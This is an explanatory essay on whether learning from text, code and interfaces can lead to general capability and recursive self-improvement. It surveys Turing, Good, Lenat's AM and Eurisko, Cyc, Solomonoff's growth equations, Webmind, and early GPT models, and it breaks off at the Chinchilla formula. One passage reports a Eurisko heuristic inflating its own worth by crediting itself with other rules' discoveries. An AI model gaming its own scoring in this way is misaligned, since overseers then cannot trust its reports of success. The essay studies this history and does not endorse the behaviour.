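# Learning from text, code and interactive interfaces as a route to general capability and self-improvement

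## The argument, its four steps and its terms

A large language model is a computer program that learns from text. During training it predicts the next word in books, web pages and source code billions of times, and each error leads to a small correction of the numbers inside it. After training, it can answer questions, work through mathematical problems and write software. Everything it receives or produces consists of discrete symbols, such as letters, digits, commands, moves in a game and error messages. The term "symbolic experience" refers here to all of this.

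According to an argument from 1948, a machine can become very capable through symbolic experience. On this view, it can learn language, mathematics and programming without a body, and then find mathematics that no person has written down. Because people build such machines out of mathematics and programs, it can eventually help build better ones. Much of the present interest is in this last step. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that the abilities of AI systems could then grow faster than institutions can absorb.

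People tend to give the argument in one breath, but it contains four separate claims:

1. Text, code and interfaces (games, browsers, terminals and other software in which a machine acts and sees what its action changed) hold enough structure for a learner to acquire language, mathematics and programming.
2. A computer can check mathematics and programs by itself, so the learner can go beyond the texts it started from.
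3. Building AI consists largely of mathematics, programming and computer experiments, so skill in these feeds back into better AI.
4. The feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

Anyone can accept one of these and reject the next, and each calls for different evidence.

### Where the argument can break

To predict the word after "the capital of Peru is", a program does better with some geography. To predict the next line of a proof, it does better with some mathematics. Prediction therefore favours a learner that picks up whatever lies behind the words, so far as the words carry traces of it. How far that goes is an empirical matter, and the most useful tests are problems newer than the training text, because no copy of the answer can be sitting in it. A learner that solves them, and still solves them after the examiner changes the names and numbers, has acquired something more general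 than the text. If small changes of wording defeat it, memory is the likelier explanation. (An old philosophical objection is that such a learner lacks grounding, the connection between a symbol and what it stands for, however well it scores.)

A learner that acquires all the mathematics in its texts might still only imitate them. Mathematics and programming offer hope of going further because a computer can run a program on test cases, or go through a formal proof line by line, without a person judging the result. The learner can then make its own attempts and learn from those that pass. But checking doesn't produce correct answers, so if every attempt fails, the learner has nothing to learn from. The method also doesn't carry over easily to other subjects. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the research literature, reports that training on a model's own output works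 for code and mathematics but degrades where nobody can check the answers.

The relevant evidence for this step is therefore whether a learner becomes able to solve problems it could not solve before, especially problems that no person had solved.

Success there would not settle whether the skill helps in building AI. A chess program can learn to beat every human player by playing against itself, and still contribute nothing to the design of the next chess program. Whether skill in mathematics and programming is more useful depends on what AI research consists of. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the work by the two main jobs in an AI company. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, find bugs, make programs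 run faster and collect data. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas deserve the available compute (the processing power of the company's chips). The engineers' work is mostly programming, but it is less clear how to classify the scientists' work, because nobody can check a choice of research direction the way a computer checks a proof. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, makes nearly the same distinction and places the remaining gap between AI and human researchers in the choice of goals.

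How much that gap matters is partly a matter of arithmetic. If AI instantly does the work that used to take half of researchers' time, research can go at most twice as fast, and if that work took nine tenths of their time, at most ten times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, and Toner and colleagues use it in one of their scenarios, in which the tasks that are hard to automate limit the pace of research. In another, which they call the expanding pie, people keep discovering that progress needs some new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make. It would help to distinguish these scenarios if we knew how often people have to step in, whether new human tasks keep appearing, and for what fraction of improvements an AI would deserve first authorship. Toner and colleagues suggest this last indicator.

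Even an AI that did all of the research might not set off a lasting acceleration, because ideas may become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes automatable research from self-sustaining acceleration, which earlier writers often merged. Research is automatable when AI can, on its own, make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI is enough to speed up progress even if outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, do not grow.

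Their model makes the condition exact. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which the output changes when the input changes by one per cent. Multiply the elasticities around the loop, add the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, and the result must exceed 1:

direct effect of past discoveries + (response of discovery to AI capability × response of capability to better algorithms) > 1

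The threshold is 1 because the growth rate is the flow of new algorithmic progress divided by the existing stock. When the stock is one per cent larger, the flow has to be at least one per cent larger, or the growth rate falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a one per cent gain in algorithms makes AI two per cent more capable, that each per cent of capability adds 0.3 per cent to the flow of discoveries, and that the direct effect is 0.2. The sum is 0.2 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.8, so growth slows unless someone adds people or chips. If the 0.3 were 0.5 instead, the sum would be 1.2, and growth would speed up without more people or chips for as long as the numbers stayed there.

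A shortage of chips could slow self-improvement, because researchers need them to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. If it cannot, even a million automated researchers will be limited by the number of chips they share. The time each round of self-improvement takes also matters. According to Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), growth cannot head for infinity at a finite date unless that time shrinks rapidly towards zero, though it can still be faster than exponential. The acceleration could also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that mathematics, coding and the tuning of algorithms would speed up first, because they are easy to verify, while messier work lagged behind.

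*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. The result is a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. If it is above 1, a small gain leads to larger gains in later development cycles, and if it is below 1, the gain's effects die away. Fast progress, such as a steep rise in scores on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems), is poor evidence of whether the number is above or below 1. More staff and chips can produce rapid progress below the threshold, and a system just above it may look ordinary at first. Figures from inside the companies would be more useful. Cunningham and colleagues ask for three above all: how fast algorithms improve, how research spending divides among people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.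 In October 2026, Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much of the work AI does or how many improvements trace back to its ideas.

### How a model learns from text and from its own attempts

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens. A common word is usually one token, a rare word is several, and punctuation and programming symbols have their own tokens. Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

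Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes it as learning about language and the world by predicting tokens in vast amounts of text. This text, called the corpus, stays fixed while the model learns. At each position, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next, then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token is the correct answer.

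Training reduces the loss, which is the model's surprise at the true next token, averaged over all tokens. If the model gave that token a probability of 1/8, the surprise is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one of eight equally likely options. A probability of 1/2 gives 1 bit, and a probability of 1 gives 0 bits. In general, the surprise in bits is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave the true token. (Papers often use natural logarithms and give the result in nats; 3 bits are about 2.08 nats.) A low loss means the model predicts well, but it doesn't show which abilities the model gained in training.

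After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller corpus chosen for a purpose, such as questions with good answers or worked solutions. The simplest form of fine-tuning uses the same procedure as pretraining and has the same limit, because the model still learns to reproduce what somebody else wrote.

Reinforcement learning uses a reward in place of the example. Developers might give the model an algebra problem and have it write eight solutions. A verifier, a program that decides whether an answer is right, compares the eight results with an answer key, and two match. Training then makes the model more likely to write solutions like those two and less likely to write the others. The model wrote the successful solutions itself, so no person had to write them first.

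Verifiers differ in which errors they miss. An answer key accepts a correct number even when the reasoning behind it is faulty. A test suite runs a program on chosen cases and misses errors that appear only in other cases. A proof checker is much stricter. In Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, the computer checks every step. However, most mathematics exists only in ordinary prose and has to be translated into a language such as Lean before it can be checked this way. Automatic translation, which researchers call autoformalization, may change the meaning of a statement, so even a flawless proof may prove something other than what the mathematician meant.

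Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, helps to show what such training has changed. A model that solves each problem in a set one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10 per cent, but a pass@10 of about 65 per cent if its attempts are independent. Training that raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k unchanged for very large k has made the model more reliable at things it could already do. That is valuable, but it does not show that a learner can go beyond its corpus.

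An interface gives the learner feedback on its own actions and mistakes, which no corpus can do. The record of a chess game shows only the moves the players made, but in a live game the learner can try a different move and see the position that follows. Similarly, a file of source code shows a finished program, while a terminal runs the learner's own faulty program and returns the error message. This feedback may also help the learner form a world model, an internal representation of the state and rules of whatever produced the data. To act, a language model needs a harness, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions and passes its commands to the interface. A better harness can raise a score without any change to the model.

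### What recursive self-improvement means

In the broad sense, recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses "self" to mean only that the process feeds into itself, so no single program has to rewrite its own code. The process can involve a whole laboratory, with people, several models, automatic tests and many chips.

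Writers disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. In a note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, two of the economists behind the elasticity model identify three uses of the term. Some people apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities to the next model's development. Others reserve it for feedback that makes growth faster than exponential, and a third group reserves it for development without people. Anthropic's essay uses the term in the third sense, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. But Cunningham (2026) records in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Jack Clark, who co-wrote the essay, also allows a "prosaic" version in which the productivity of AI companies compounds. Builders of software agents use the term more broadly still. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) lists several systems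 that improve prompts, tools or memory but leave the model itself unchanged.

*ZGCM-1* (2026), the technical report on an open model, divides autonomy into five levels. At the first, people direct and carry out the work, and AI assists with single steps. At the second, AI runs procedures that people have specified. At the third, it manages routine work but needs approval for important decisions. At the fourth, it plans, executes and repeats the work within objectives that people set. At the fifth, it also chooses the objectives and coordinates improvement across all stages of research. According to Sarma and colleagues, as of October 2026 no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

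A high place on this scale does not make the feedback self-sustaining, because an AI could run every stage of research alone and still find less with each round. In Burtsev's model, gains can compound with people still in the loop, provided that the laboratory tests the AI's contributions efficiently and builds them into the next system.

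## Plans for machines that learn from symbols alone, 1948 to 2001

### Turing's machine without a body

In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing wrote a report called *Intelligent Machinery* for his employer, Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He wrote that one way to build a thinking machine would be to replace every part of a human being with machinery, using cameras for eyes, microphones for ears, and wheels and motors for limbs. The machine would then have to roam the countryside to find things out for itself. Turing thought this was probably the sure way to build a thinking machine, but that it would be far too slow. He proposed instead to see what a "brain" could do more or less without a body, and he listed five fields for it to work in: games, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics.

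He compared the fields by how much contact with the outside world they need. Games and cryptography need the least, since a chess machine only has to take in positions and announce its moves. Translation and mathematics need a little more, and he advised keeping to branches of mathematics that use few diagrams. Cryptography attracted him because it resembles physics, with the intercepted messages corresponding to the evidence and the cipher to the laws of nature. Learning a language would be the most impressive of the five, but he doubted that a machine could do it through symbols alone, because it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and movement.

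In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) estimated that sixty programmers would need about fifty years to write an adult mind by hand, so he suggested writing a child's mind and educating it. Rewards would make the machine more likely to repeat its last action, and punishments would make it less likely. But a reward carries very little information. A pupil who had to guess a poem, with only a yes or no from the teacher, would need an enormous number of guesses. Turing therefore wanted a second channel for instructions in a symbolic language. The machine might lack legs or even eyes. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, as an example of how education can succeed without any particular sense, as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

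Turing ended with two possible starting points: an abstract activity such as chess, or buying the machine the best sense organs available and teaching it English by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and thought people should try both.

In the same paper, Turing raised an early version of the question about feedback. He compared a mind to a nuclear reactor and an idea to a neutron entering it. In a reactor below a critical size, the disturbance dies away, while in a larger one the neutron sets off a growing chain reaction. Most human minds seemed to him to be below the critical size, and he asked whether a machine could be above it. Burtsev uses a reproduction number to ask the same question about the development of AI, though Turing's chain reaction consisted of ideas and did not involve a machine building its successor.

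Turing taught a small child machine a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He died in 1954, and his 1948 report first appeared in print in 1968.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, applied the feedback to the design of machines. The argument of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, takes only a few lines:

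1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first such machine is thus the last invention people need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

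The third step is nearly true by definition. People built the first machine, and it is a better designer than they are, so it should be able to improve on their work. The fourth step needs more support, because an endless series of improvements can still add up to a limited total. If the second machine gains 10 points on the first, the third gains 5 on the second, the next 2.5, and so on, the total gain never reaches 20. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, makes the related point that even if people can build a machine as intelligent as themselves, and that machine can do the same, it does not follow that either can go on improving without limit.

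Good's own plan for building the machine had little to do with reading or programming. He thought its designers would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and he offered a theory of how groups of nerve cells store memories and meanings, adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb. In a 1959 report quoted by Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organisation, he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which means between about 1972 and 1989. By 1965 he thought an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not within the twentieth century (quoted at length in *Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge). Nobody built a machine on Good's theory of the brain, and both forecasts failed. His argument lasted because it doesn't depend on how anyone builds the first machine.

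### AM and Eurisko

The first program to come anywhere near the loop was AM, which worked in elementary mathematics. Douglas Lenat wrote it at Stanford University for his 1976 doctoral thesis. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) describes how he gave AM about a hundred basic concepts from set theory, most of them barely filled in, but nothing about numbers. He also gave it 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking at extreme cases or generalising a concept that has proved useful.

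Each concept was a record with fields for its definition, its known examples and its estimated worth. AM also kept an agenda, a list of small tasks, each with reasons for doing it. It repeatedly took the task with the best reasons, ran the heuristics that applied to it, recorded the results and added any new tasks the heuristics proposed.

AM created new concepts by altering old ones, which was easy because it stored definitions as short Lisp programs. For example, two lists are equal if their first items are equal and the rest of the lists are equal too. If a heuristic deletes the comparison of the first items, the remaining program steps through both lists together and checks only whether they end at the same time. It now tests whether the lists have the same length, which is close to the idea of number. AM reached multiplication later. Running multiplication backwards gives the divisors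 of a number, and examining the extreme cases leads to the numbers with exactly two divisors, which are the primes.

In about an hour, AM went from sets to natural numbers, arithmetic and the unique factorisation of numbers into primes. It found regularities in examples and proposed them as conjectures, but proved none of them.

AM then stopped producing interesting results. Lenat's first explanation was that it was still exploring number theory with heuristics written for sets and had no means of finding better ones. The obvious remedy was to have the program explore heuristics too. Lenat's *The Nature of Heuristics* (1980) gives a good reason for optimism. Unlike most sciences, mathematics, programming and games let a program collect its own data, because people can formalise them completely inside the machine. A program can also record its own behaviour, so it can study its own heuristics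 in the same way.

This turned out to be much harder than it looked. When Lenat applied AM's methods to heuristics, the altered rules were almost always useless, and often worse than useless. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown attributed much of AM's success to Lisp, which is so close to mathematics that a small random change to a short Lisp definition often yields another meaningful concept. A heuristic written in Lisp is a long piece of code, and a small change to it usually yields nonsense.

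Lenat and Brown's article directly followed a critique in the same journal by Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna, who had compared Lenat's written account of AM with what the program seemed to do. They complained that impressive programs were taking the place of clearly stated theories. From Lenat's description, a reader could not tell how much of a discovery came from general heuristics and how much from details he had built into the code, so nobody else could check the claims or build on them. Lenat and Brown in effect concede much of this, since they shift the credit from the heuristics to the representation Lenat had chosen.

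Eurisko, Lenat's next program, used a language designed to give heuristics the same advantage. He broke each heuristic into dozens of entries, such as its conditions, its actions and its average running time, so that changing one entry usually produced another sensible heuristic. Heuristics were now concepts like any others, so a heuristic could operate on other heuristics and on itself.

Eurisko's best-known test was a war game called Traveller, in which players design a fleet within a budget of a trillion credits. The journalist George Johnson counted some fifty factors in the design of a single ship (*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, 1984). Lenat wrote in *EURISKO* (1983) that he entered 146 concepts from the rulebook by hand, and that the program then fought simulated battles and adjusted its estimates, lowering the value of energy guns, for instance, once it found that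 a ship could carry enough armour to stop them. Eurisko's fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new fleet. Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the win and the program about 40, because he had gone through its results and removed the bad ideas.

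Eurisko was less successful at improving itself. Lenat stored its control program in a form that Eurisko could modify, but every modification caused bugs. He attributed the bugs to Eurisko's poor mastery of programming and poor models of learning. One new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible worth. Lenat took some time to find that it had done this by adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule produced a valuable conjecture.

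Few people took the work further. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, found it strange that later programs made almost no use of Eurisko's ideas, and guessed that this was because the source code was not open and the design was too complex to rebuild quickly. Others concluded that no machine can improve itself without bound, a view Hall calls the "bootstrap fallacy". Every system that people had tried had stopped improving. There was also a theoretical reason to expect this, since any learner has to favour some ideas over others, and the more strongly it does so, the faster it learns and the sooner it gets stuck. AM's affinity for Lisp-like mathematics explains both why it learned quickly and why it stopped making progress.

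Hall nevertheless rejected the fallacy, for two reasons. Evolution also searches and builds on what it finds, so by the same reasoning it should have stopped at single-celled life. And science as a whole has no visible limit, even though each scientist has one. The second argument, which he found the most convincing, shows that a large community of human minds can keep making progress, but not how to write a program that can.

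### Cyc

Lenat himself concluded that his programs had known too little. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, which he and Edward Feigenbaum first presented in 1987, learning takes place at the fringe of what a system already knows. To understand a new thing, it needs old things to compare it with, and Eurisko had very few. They proposed three stages:

1. People enter a large part of everyday knowledge by hand, including facts too obvious for any encyclopedia, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once.
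2. When the system knows enough to make sense of ordinary text, it takes over most of the work by reading, and people answer its questions.
3. When it has read what people know, it proposes and carries out research of its own.

The plan assumes that each stage makes the next one easier. Hand entry proceeds at a steady pace, but reading should speed up as the system learns more, so it should eventually overtake hand entry. Lenat had begun the first stage, the Cyc project, in 1984, and expected the crossover within about ten years, but it didn't happen. Cyc grew to millions of hand-written statements and found commercial uses, and its staff were still adding to it by hand when Lenat died in 2023. The plan's main assumption was also hard to test, because as long as Cyc could not read, its builders could always say that it did not yet know enough.

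### Solomonoff's timetable

Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that gave the field of AI its name, thought machines would have to learn to read. The meaning of a word changes with its context, sometimes subtly, and he doubted that people could ever program all the nuances. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) lists such a machine as a milestone in a forecast that runs from the Dartmouth meeting to machines that far surpass human science.

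| Milestone | What it consists of | When |
|---|---|---|
| A | The Dartmouth meeting | 1956 |
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years after 1985, with 2 to 25 much likelier |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read almost any English text and use what it reads | Perhaps 5 to 10 years after B |
| E | Problem solving near the human level in several fields | A few years after C and D |
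| F | A capacity near that of all computer scientists together | About 10 years after E |
| G | Many times that capacity | About 11 years after F |

For milestone E he wanted to begin with mathematics and science, computer science in particular, because the artificial researchers could then help to build more of themselves. He wrote this feedback as two equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, counted so that the human community at the start is 1. Let p be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Then:

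dc/dt = R p

dp/dt = A c p

In the first equation, spending adds researchers, and adds more when computing is cheap. In the second, computing power per dollar grows at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A at 0.173 a year, so that a community of constant size 1 would halve the price of computing every four years, roughly the pace he saw in 1985.

To combine them, divide the second equation by the first, which gives dp/dc = A c / R. Integrating from the starting point gives p = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R), and putting this into the first equation gives:

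dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

When c is large, only the squared term matters, and the equation has the form dx/dt = kx². The solution takes two lines. Dividing by x² and integrating from the starting value x₀ gives 1/x₀ − 1/x = kt, and therefore:

x = x₀ / (1 − k x₀ t)

At t = 1/(k x₀) the denominator is zero and x is infinite. The first doubling takes 1/(2k x₀), and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before because x is twice as large. Infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on add up to 1. Under ordinary exponential growth, dx/dt = kx, every doubling takes equally long and x is finite at every date.

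Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would cost $100 billion. After forty years of falling prices, they would cost $100 million. If $10 million were spent each year from then on, his equations would reach infinity in about 11 years, around 2036. He did not take the infinity literally, since it usually means that the equations have stopped being valid. He expected a hundredfold increase by that date instead.

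He identified the continued fall in the price of computing as the critical part, and admitted that he was relying on faith in past performance for technologies nobody had yet discovered. The argument depends mainly on the second equation, which assumes that doubling the community always doubles its rate of progress, however much it has already found. Under that assumption, a community a thousand times as large would have to halve the price of computing every day and a half, far less time than it takes to build a chip factory.

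Solomonoff's equations assume that each halving of the price takes the same amount of research as the one before. If each halving instead takes more research by some fixed multiple, the model still reaches infinity when the multiple is less than two, but later. At exactly two, growth becomes exponential, and above two it is slower than exponential. Modern growth models try to estimate quantities like this multiple from data.

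Events have also not followed the order he expected. He considered the general theory of problem solving the most critical bottleneck and thought it had to come before everything else. Language models can now read almost any English text, although nobody has developed the theory.

### Webmind and code as a sense

By 2001 the internet held far more machine-readable text than Lenat's staff could type in. Ben Goertzel and about 45 colleagues at a start-up called Webmind were building a program to read it. In *Digital Intuition* (2001), Goertzel predicted that within one to three years the program would hold intelligent conversations in English about what it had found on the internet, about financial markets and about itself. He expected a second version one to three years after that, by about 2007, which would understand mathematics and modify its own source code. It would keep making itself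 more intelligent while its engineers also improved it.

The program was a large network of concepts and links, in which many small processes looked for patterns and added new links. Separate modules handled reasoning, language, numerical data and an evolutionary search for new procedures. The team had the most trouble with language. They first tried to have the system learn it from raw text, without labels or rules, and this failed. They then derived grammar rules from texts that linguists had annotated by hand, but such rules are of limited use to a system that cannot adapt them itself. Finally they built "Baby Webmind", which was meant to learn words as a child does, by doing things with its teachers, in an environment of files, directories and streams of financial data. This was a third option beside Turing's two starting points, because the teachers and the machine could point at and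 name things in a shared world made of symbols.

At the start of 2001 all the modules ran together for the first time. The system had millions of nodes, billions of links and hundreds of parameters that affected one another, and it was much too slow. In April the company was filing for bankruptcy, and several dozen of its developers were working unpaid. Goertzel used the ideas in later projects, Novamente and OpenCog, but the two versions he had forecast never appeared. Because the company failed before the test was finished, the outcome is weak evidence about the design. The failure to learn language from raw text is stronger evidence, because it happened while the company still had money, and Goertzel remarked that such attempts had traditionally failed.

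Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought early researchers had made a basic mistake by leaving out the senses. They had assumed that perception was irrelevant to general intelligence, but in his view human concepts are built on it. He did not conclude from this that a machine needs a camera, and proposed a sense modality for code. People see edges, surfaces and objects without effort because the visual cortex detects them, but they have no equivalent for computer programs and must work them out step by step. A machine with a sense for code would perceive the structure of a program as directly as people perceive a chair, which would give it an advantage over human programmers in the work that self-improvement requires.

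The institute never built such a system, and Yudkowsky turned to studying how to make a self-improving machine safe. The programs that later learned to write software well have no special component for code and process it as they do English, one token at a time.

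## What predicting text taught, and how much text there is, 2018 to 2026

Webmind's developers could not get a program to learn language from raw text. Language models later did so by predicting text, an exercise that goes back to Claude Shannon's 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*. Shannon, the founder of information theory, asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time to estimate how much information a letter of English carries.

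In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the subject guessed 89 correctly on the first try. Most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible. In a second version, the subject kept guessing until the answer was right, and Shannon wrote down the number of guesses. For a passage of 102 symbols, 79 of those numbers were ones. An identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could turn the numbers back into the passage. The numbers therefore contain the same information as the passage, but they take up less space because most of them are ones. Shannon calculated from such results that a letter carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits when the reader knows the 100 letters before it. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, each would carry about 4.75 bits.

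Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having a single subject guess the next letter of a text. In *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii repeated the experiment with many online workers and estimated about 1.2 bits per character.

### Prediction as compression

Identical copies of a language model can compress and decompress text using arithmetic coding. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them. It keeps the stretch for the token that actually comes next, then divides that stretch in the same way for the following token. If the model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the remaining stretch is 1/64 wide, and it takes about 6 bits to specify a number inside it. The surprisals of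 the three tokens are 1, 2 and 3 bits, which also add up to 6. The length of the compressed text matches the total surprisal to within a bit or two, so training that lowers a model's loss also makes it a better compressor.

Matt Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, saw in this a way to measure intelligence. Completing the sentence "Roses are ..." seems to take the same knowledge as answering the question "What are roses?" If a program knows how probable every string of text is, it can work out how probable each answer to a question is:

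P(answer given question) = P(question followed by answer) / P(question)

A program that assigned the same probabilities to text as people do would answer as people do, and so could pass Turing's imitation game, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. The best compressor Mahoney tried needed 1.86 bits per character for *Alice in Wonderland*, while experiments with people had put the entropy of such prose at 1.3 bits per character or less.

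In *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, Mahoney answers the objection that people are intelligent but bad at compressing text. He argues that people are good at the hard part, telling likely sentences from unlikely ones, but fail at assigning codes consistently, which is easy for a computer. He thought a program would have to learn its knowledge of language, because 22 years of typing facts into Cyc had shown how much work the alternative was. He considered it an open question whether unlabelled text was enough to learn from.

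Some evidence suggests that models learn more than the statistics of words from predicting text. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used Chinchilla, a language model trained mostly on text, to compress photographs and recorded speech. It reduced patches of photographs to 48 per cent of their original size (43.4 in the paper's abstract), compared with 58.5 per cent for the image format PNG. It also compressed speech more than the audio format FLAC did. Small models trained only on Wikipedia made the same images larger. However, these figures exclude the size of Chinchilla itself, which takes up about 140 times as much space as the gigabyte of data it was compressing.

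*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) repeated Shannon's guessing game with four language models, giving them up to about 10,000 characters of preceding text. With 100 characters, the results fell within Shannon's bounds. With more, the models' predictions of web pages kept improving, with no sign of levelling off. One model, which the researchers trained themselves, learned to use the nearest characters quickly and distant ones much more slowly. Later training may therefore matter most for learning what connects one page to the next, such as a plot or an argument.

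### GPT-2 and GPT-3

In 2018 developers typically pretrained a model on text and then fine-tuned it separately for each task on thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI built its first GPT model this way. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, suspected that fine-tuning might be unnecessary. The web is full of accidental demonstrations of tasks, such as an article that quotes a French sentence and then gives it in English. To predict the English well, a model has to translate. In principle, a model that predicted all text perfectly would also be perfect at every task that appears in text, but it was uncertain how close a real model could get.

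GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It was trained on about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, from pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and other users had voted for. On a test of questions about a passage, GPT-2 matched or beat three of four earlier systems without using any of the 127,000 training examples those systems had learned from.

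GPT-2 also needed only 0.98 bits per character to encode a sample of Wikipedia, which its developers had removed from its corpus. The sample uses 27 characters, like Shannon's, so GPT-2 was roughly as good at the game as a person. Mahoney had written that such a program would have solved the problem of modelling language, although he distinguished this from building something useful. GPT-2 supports the distinction, because it often lost the thread after a few paragraphs. (It would also have done badly on his benchmark, which counts the size of the program. GPT-2's parameters take up about 3 gigabytes and the benchmark text only one.)

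GPT-3 followed in 2020, with 175 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens of filtered web pages, books and Wikipedia. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) mainly wanted to know whether it could pick up a task from its prompt, the text a user gives it. They gave it between 10 and 100 solved examples followed by an unsolved one, and let it continue the text. Its parameters did not change, so it retained nothing from the examples after the text ended.

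It is hard to tell whether a model learns a task from the examples in its prompt or recognises it from training. Brown and colleagues therefore invented tasks that were unlikely to appear on the web, such as removing the stray punctuation from "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". GPT-3 solved 8 per cent of these punctuation puzzles without examples and 67 per cent with them. But it could almost never restore a word spelled backwards, with or without examples.

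Arithmetic was a better test, because no model can memorise the answers to all possible sums. The scores here are rounded from a table in *a survey on GPT-3* (2022).

| Digits in each number | Addition, no examples | Addition, with examples | Subtraction, no examples | Subtraction, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 100% | 58% | 99% |
| 3 | 34% | 80% | 48% | 94% |
| 4 | 4% | 26% | 8% | 27% |
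| 5 | 1% | 9% | 1% | 10% |

Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the 2,000 three-digit addition problems they used to test GPT-3 and found only 17. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as failing to carry a 1. Both findings are evidence against the model having simply memorised the answers.

But GPT-3 had not learned the school method either. It got 80 per cent of three-digit sums right but only 9 per cent of five-digit sums. If it had been adding column by column with occasional errors, its three-digit score would imply about 93 per cent accuracy per column, and it should have solved about 69 per cent of five-digit sums.

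GPT-3's trouble with arithmetic came partly from how numbers were split into tokens. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports that fixed vocabularies break long numbers into tokens unpredictably, and that models do better at arithmetic with numbers that are common in their training data. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) describes a version of the much smaller GPT-2 that was fine-tuned on numbers split into separate digits. It did well with four- and five-digit numbers, except at multiplication. Even with an easier notation, a model may still lack a general rule. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) reports that Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, had no general algorithm for adding two numbers. GPT-3 seems to have had a set of partial procedures that worked best on the kinds of numbers that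 appeared most often in its training data.

### The Chinchilla formula

GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and developers wanted to know whether size was the best use of their computing budgets. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, answered with a formula, which they fitted to the results of more than 400 training runs:

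L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

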